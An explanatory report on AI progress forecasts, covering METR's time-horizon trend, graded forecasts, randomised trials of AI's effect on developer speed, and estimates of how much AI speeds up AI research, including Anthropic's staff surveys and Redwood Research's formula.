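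METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. At 131 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

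To get a date from this trend, a forecaster also has to decide which horizon counts as human level. The table starts from a hypothetical model with a horizon of 10 hours.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 131 days | Every 165 days | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2.7 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
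| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 3.9 years | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |

The horizons are uncertain. METR had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. Other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35% at a 50% success rate and raise them by up to 100% at an 80% success rate.

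The doubling time is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. A twofold error in the current horizon therefore shifts a forecast date by only one doubling, or about four months. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

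Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons thus required little improvement in ability, and a straight line through it may overstate the progress of systems from that period.

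The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizons to estimate the amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) needed to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method serviceable but list "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

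That method can also produce sudden changes. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, after a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

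### Scores after 18 months

None of this can show when human-level AI will arrive, but we can check who has been more accurate so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with results. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so the review includes Todd's own answers.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
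|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
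| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, though AI experts underestimated it too. On the two benchmarks at the top of the table, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist underestimated progress by even more than Todd did. Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% more than three years before then.

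The largest miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median date in the December 2024 forecast, from the most recent round of the survey by Grace's team (reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), was about 28 years too late. LEAP's experts came closer a year later, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. His forecast has a squared-error score of 0.86, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

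Todd attributes some of the misses to people thinking in percentage points when progress was closer to doubling. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in one period, adding five points in each of the next three periods gives 25%, while doubling it each time gives 80%. Doubling cannot continue near 100%, but the difference is large when scores are low. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

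Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and Todd considers the error small. Things they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, so at worst they were a year late, or took three times as long as predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found a worse record. Four of five settled predictions by prominent people had missed their deadlines, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about what executives usually forecast.

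The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was also somewhat too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

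Some forecasters anticipated AI progress better. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the medians mostly good. The median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath and 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. The median was 20 points too low only on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. People who choose to enter an AI forecasting survey may follow the field more closely than a panel of economists and policy staff, and one year ahead is easier to predict than two.

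Todd's results are also correlated. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so the six rows of the table are closer to one surprise than to six. Slower progress over those 18 months could have made the superforecasters' predictions look accurate. The results are good evidence that most people underestimated progress in this period, but much weaker evidence about which group will be right about 2035.

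*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least four-fifths of their own current work by then. Anthropic's employees see new models first and have a financial interest in them.

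### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark stops being useful once systems solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath scores have reached 94%, so further improvement can add at most six points. METR had a similar problem in early 2026, because none of the tasks behind its estimates took a person more than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at almost every task, its estimated time horizon depends on a few failures and on the shape of the fitted curve. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but such tasks are expensive to time and difficult to grade.

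Models did less well on open-ended tasks. As Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but no such check exists for choosing a promising research question. A trend measured on checkable tasks may therefore overstate AI's ability to do a whole job.

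*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare extrapolations of METR's time horizons with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work there. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 131 days, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 22 months, which would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2027 but little to one for 2047. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer.

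Mertens and colleagues found slower change across ordinary office work than the doubling of time horizons might suggest. Success on text-based tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. These rates count work of only minimally sufficient quality as a success, and many jobs include work that isn't text-based.

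Even a perfect benchmark score would help forecast only AI's impact, not the share of tasks it is used for. At the end of 2025, models could solve 40% of FrontierMath's problems, but people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which Todd counts among their correct predictions.

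## AI's effect on software developers' speed

A benchmark score shows which tasks AI can do by itself, but not how much time it saves people who use it at work. METR, the group behind the time horizons, measured AI's effect on programmers' speed in a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers themselves had all expected AI to speed up the work.

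### How the trial worked

The sixteen developers who took part were regular contributors to established open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Nearly all had used AI chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR provided and trained them to use. They mostly ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

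Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer was allowed, but not required, to use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can rise if AI writes longer code. METR's developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so longer code could not distort the result.

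Developers reported their own times, including any time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on reported times and 25% based on the recordings, so misreporting does not explain the result.

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had estimated that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

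log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(estimated time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. β measures the difference in log time between tasks of the same estimated length with and without access to AI, so e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. A β of 0.174 corresponds to the published slowdown of 19%.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
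|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the trial only just rules out no effect. The trial is much stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Even at +2%, the 100-minute task would take 102 minutes with AI, about 40 more than the economists and machine-learning experts predicted. Those experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR had offered to pay them more for accurate answers.

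A forecaster who ignored the experts and relied on earlier experiments could have been just as wrong. Two experiments had found that AI cut completion time by 21% and 56%, and the experts' average forecasts were about halfway between those figures. Both experiments measured speed on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which differed from the work the experts were forecasting.

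### What the developers knew

Developers estimated fairly well how long each task would take. The correlation between their estimates and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In forecasting terms, the developers estimated the baseline much better than the percentage impact of AI.

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least benefit. A forecaster could therefore reasonably ask developers to rank tasks by how much AI will help, and use a trial to estimate the average effect.

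Using the tool barely changed the developers' estimates of its average effect on their speed. A developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so the error is hard to notice. Working with AI may also feel faster because it takes less effort. Some developers said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

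### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten.

Overconfidence in AI may have led developers to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that it had little to add. They reported that it worked badly in large, complex codebases. Its suggestions were often unusable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them. They spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line of code had to stay so that older data would still work.

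There was little evidence for several explanations that would have undermined the trial. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower with it. Of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, only three showed a developer using it. Some developers did not finish all their assigned tasks, but those who did were 21% slower with AI.

It is less clear whether more practice with Cursor would have helped. At first only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with it, and that person was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later corrected an earlier answer and reported over 100 hours, and the speed-up for the two together was roughly zero. With so few developers, comparisons between subgroups can suggest explanations but not confirm them.

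Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon help even the developers they had studied.

### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial had 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

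| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable for other reasons too. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

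Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the total for the remaining seven falls from 14 hours to 11, a saving of 21%.

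Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. AI looks slower if the whole wait is counted than if only the developer's minutes of attention are. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit, though only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing from the data. It also thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be. Developers' refusal to give up AI, even for paid work on projects they had chosen, is better evidence that they value it. But they might value it because it saves effort, even if it saves little time.

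### Speed and value

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do, so a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests (proposed code changes). Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. The engineer's daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 of each.

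METR assumes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so an extra document is worth more when there are more pull requests, and vice versa.

| What is compared | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old tasks, without and with AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| Time needed for the new tasks, without and with AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times |

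The engineer can truthfully say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but that work is worth only 2.2 times as much as a day's work before AI. The gap can be much larger if people use AI for work that was hardly worth doing before. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick.

The value gain falls between the two speed gains if people choose their tasks to produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each one. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect, so the value gain may not always fall in that range in practice.

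### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these questions, the median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

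METR asked about value in several ways to check whether each person's answers were consistent. It asked how long equally valuable work would take without AI, and also asked about the fraction of the value. Someone who would need two months to match one month's work should put the fraction at about half. The answers were moderately correlated, but the two questions gave noticeably different results. METR also scored every response for contradictions and removed the 10 most contradictory of the original 359.

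Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR looked for outside evidence. Seven respondents had claimed gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence because employers receive much of the value of an employee's work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or too cautious.

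The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer a long survey about AI.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how large the exaggeration could be. Its developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, which means working 1.3 times as fast, the same figure that survey respondents gave for value in March 2025. Their measured speed with AI was 0.84 times their speed without it. If survey respondents overstated the gain by the same factor in 2026, their median of 2 times would fall to about 1.3. But the survey had different respondents and asked about value rather than speed, and nobody has shown that the error stayed the same size. METR knows of no other study that has compared developers' impressions with measured results for the same people and the same quantity.

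### Field studies in 2026

In field studies, developers don't have to give up AI, so researchers need another way to make a fair comparison. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers completed 24% more pull requests (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%) than expected from the trend among colleagues who used neither tool. If working hours and the size of pull requests stayed the same, each pull request took 19% less time.

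The engineers who used the agents had chosen to do so, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the gain reflects a difference that existed before the engineers started using agents. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents rather than the whole effect of AI. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

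Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all. They found that AI agents increased lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but they found no significant increase in completed work items or projects, and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so human reviewers became the bottleneck.

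A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang also found a smaller gain in releases than in coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Releases on popular app stores increased, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Some drawbacks of AI tools may appear only after a task is finished. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left them to write it themselves. The agent made them more productive but harmed their understanding of the code. A trial that measures time only until the code is accepted would miss any time developers later lose because they understand the code less well.

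These results are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while individual studies typically used only five. A forecaster who averages "productivity gains" from these studies could be averaging measures of typing speed with measures of finished products.

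METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also describes a pilot that compared two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants always had AI and could not withhold tasks, which removes two of the main problems with the second trial. But the pilot covered only one task, and it did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

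### How long a trial's result stays useful

Developers did most of the tasks in METR's first trial in February and March 2025, and METR published the result in July. Between those dates, the length of tasks that AI could finish roughly doubled by METR's measure. The 19% slowdown was therefore a poor estimate of the newest tools' effect by the time it was published, but it was still good evidence about the forecasts people had made for the older tools.

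Two trials are too few to establish a trend. If the change from +19% to −18% took about eight months and continued in a straight line, programming would take no time some 18 months later. The interval for the returning developers, −38% to +9%, is consistent with either rapid improvement or very little. A forecast for 2030 therefore still requires a judgment about how much the tools will improve.

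The reasons for a trial's result can stay useful longer than the percentage itself. More reliable AI should reduce the 9% of time that developers spent checking and cleaning up its output. It would not by itself give their colleagues more time to review code, so a forecaster who expects faster coding should also consider who will review the code.

Comparing work with and without AI will also get harder. As more developers refuse to work without it, those who still agree to do so become less typical. Developers who rarely program by hand may also get slower at it, which would increase AI's measured benefit even if the tools stayed the same. Comparing each new model with the last one avoids these problems. Two successive gains of 1.8 times would multiply to about 3.2 times on the same task, but calculating the total gain over working without AI would still require a reliable estimate for the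 first model.

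## How much AI will speed up AI research

Programming is a large part of AI research, so tools that speed up programmers should also speed up the development of better AI, which could then speed up research further. If this loop is strong, many years of progress could fit into a few, and most long-range AI forecasts would underestimate the pace of progress. No AI company is fully automated yet, so most estimates of the speed-up come from people who work on AI or forecast it.

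### Five researchers and an automated company

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate computers.

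The interviews had four main steps.

1. The researcher chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken in the imagined company.
2. The researcher named whatever would stop the project from going faster still, and the interviewer asked how the copies might get around each obstacle.
3. The researcher estimated how long the copies would need for the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 and 30 years.
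4. The interviewer listed possible savings, such as experiments without bugs, and asked how much each would help.

The published summary gives a range of 2 to 20 times the present pace for overall progress. The table shows the time each researcher expected with automation and, in brackets, the speed-up.

| Researcher | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
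| 1 | 2 years (1.5 times) | 4–5 years (2–2.5 times) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | – | – | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) |
| 3 | – | – | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 0.3 years (10 times) | 3–4 years (2.5–3.3 times) | – |
| 5 | 1 year (3 times) | 1–2 years (5–10 times) | – |

Only one person gave a figure above 10. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to be larger over longer periods, while Researcher 4 expected a burst followed by much slower gains. Researcher 5's lowest ten-year figure can't be right if the three-year figure is, because the last seven years of progress would then take no time.

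Most of the five experts thought the AI copies would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run. One said researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. The range of estimates is wide mainly because the experts disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same computing power.

One researcher estimated that removing all bugs would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others estimated two to five times. They may have meant different things by "bugs", since one pointed out that a flawless experiment on a misguided question could also count as one. One researcher thought that near-perfect choices in experimental design would not be "much better than what competent researchers already do", while others expected large gains from AI that had read all the published research. Running more small experiments would help only if the results held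 at larger scales, and some techniques work only in large models.

Researcher 3's answers show why a forecaster should not multiply such figures. The researcher expected a speed-up of 2 to 5 times from removing bugs, 2 to 4 times from better design, 10 times from smaller experiments and 10 to 100 times from better use of staff and computers. Multiplying these gives a speed-up of 400 to 20,000 times, but the researcher estimated overall progress at 20 times its normal pace. The savings overlap, and most apply only to the experimental part of a project.

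Forethought lists several limits. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks and thought them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Unlike the copies, real AI systems would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A company with so much labour would probably also use it to earn money, buy more computers and design better chips, which would weaken the main bottleneck. But jobs such as maintaining buildings and meeting business partners might not be automated straight away.

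### Academics, company researchers and superforecasters

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They let participants describe the future they expected instead of giving them a scenario. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects. Their predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies.

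The results of an interview study depend on who takes part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 had written papers on the subject, including critical ones, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but a sample recruited this way cannot show how common that view is in the field.

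Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve research-capable AI for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If companies do keep it internal, outsiders will have little chance to measure how much the best models speed up research.

In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

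Because this growth compounds, tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to fit three years of the old progress into one.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Supposing that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

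These medians could easily change with a few more participants. On several questions, people in the survey disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and some seem to have understood the key terms differently. The experts had backgrounds in machine learning research or AI forecasting, but METR does not consider them representative of AI experts.

The two groups also disagreed widely about the consequences. Experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, a median chance of over 18%. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and a gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration.

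The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so it will soon be time to score this forecast. Scoring it will still take judgement, because the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to compare the economic value of very different models.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has had to make such judgements about existing models. Its safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic used to rule this out with automated research tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them for that to work. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions, including a survey of 16 employees.

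Eleven of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Three thought it probably would be able to, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then said that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

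METR concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees gave little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed it did.

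Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied high risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". One of the five people contacted never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work, given the results of its own trial with developers.

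METR also objected to the threshold itself, because AI might greatly accelerate research without fully replacing anyone, for instance by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people choose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

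The same 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Estimates were higher for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported about four times as much output as without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

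### From fourfold output to faster progress

In its system card for Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's testing, Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply more of it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a simple formula for this. Redwood is an AI safety research organisation. In different notation, the formula is:

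research pace = L^a × C^(1 − a)

The model multiplies the pace of research by L^a × C^(1−a), where L is how many times as fast the staff work, C is how many times as much computing power they have for experiments, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. If both L and C are 4, research goes four times as fast whatever the weight. If the staff work four times as fast but have the same computing power, C is 1 and research goes 4^a times as fast. With Redwood's preferred weight of 0.55, that is about 2.1 times as fast.

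Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to them and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly provide. The second step is therefore:

overall pace = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

With a research pace of 2.1, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast. The table shows how much depends on the weight.

| Weight on labour | Research pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Overall pace | Staff speed-up needed to double overall pace |
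|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Redwood considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a fourfold productivity gain could speed up progress by much less than a factor of two or by slightly more. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.25 in this formula. Redwood is very sceptical of this estimate and says that the AI Futures Project's model would require only about an eightfold gain. Redwood has called on Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it.

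The disagreement may partly be about what "four times" means. Redwood's L is 4 only if AI helps the company as much as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. An employee answering a survey may be thinking only of tasks where AI is useful. Redwood's own low-confidence guess for L is about 1.55. With a weight of 0.55, that speeds up overall progress by only 18%.

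Quadrupling the staff would help less than making each person four times as fast, because more people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Running many AI agents at once has the same drawback.

With 900 times as much labour and a weight of 0.55, the formula gives overall progress about 28 times as fast, which is more than any of the five researchers interviewed expected. Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, corresponding to weights of about 0.13 to 0.50. But Redwood trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and much of the 900-fold increase came from extra copies rather than faster ones.

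### Measured output and capability indices

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Faster coding also does not speed up the rest of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. A week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 weeks, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the work would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

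AI's strongest results are on tasks with a clear score. When Anthropic asked its models to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

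During the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

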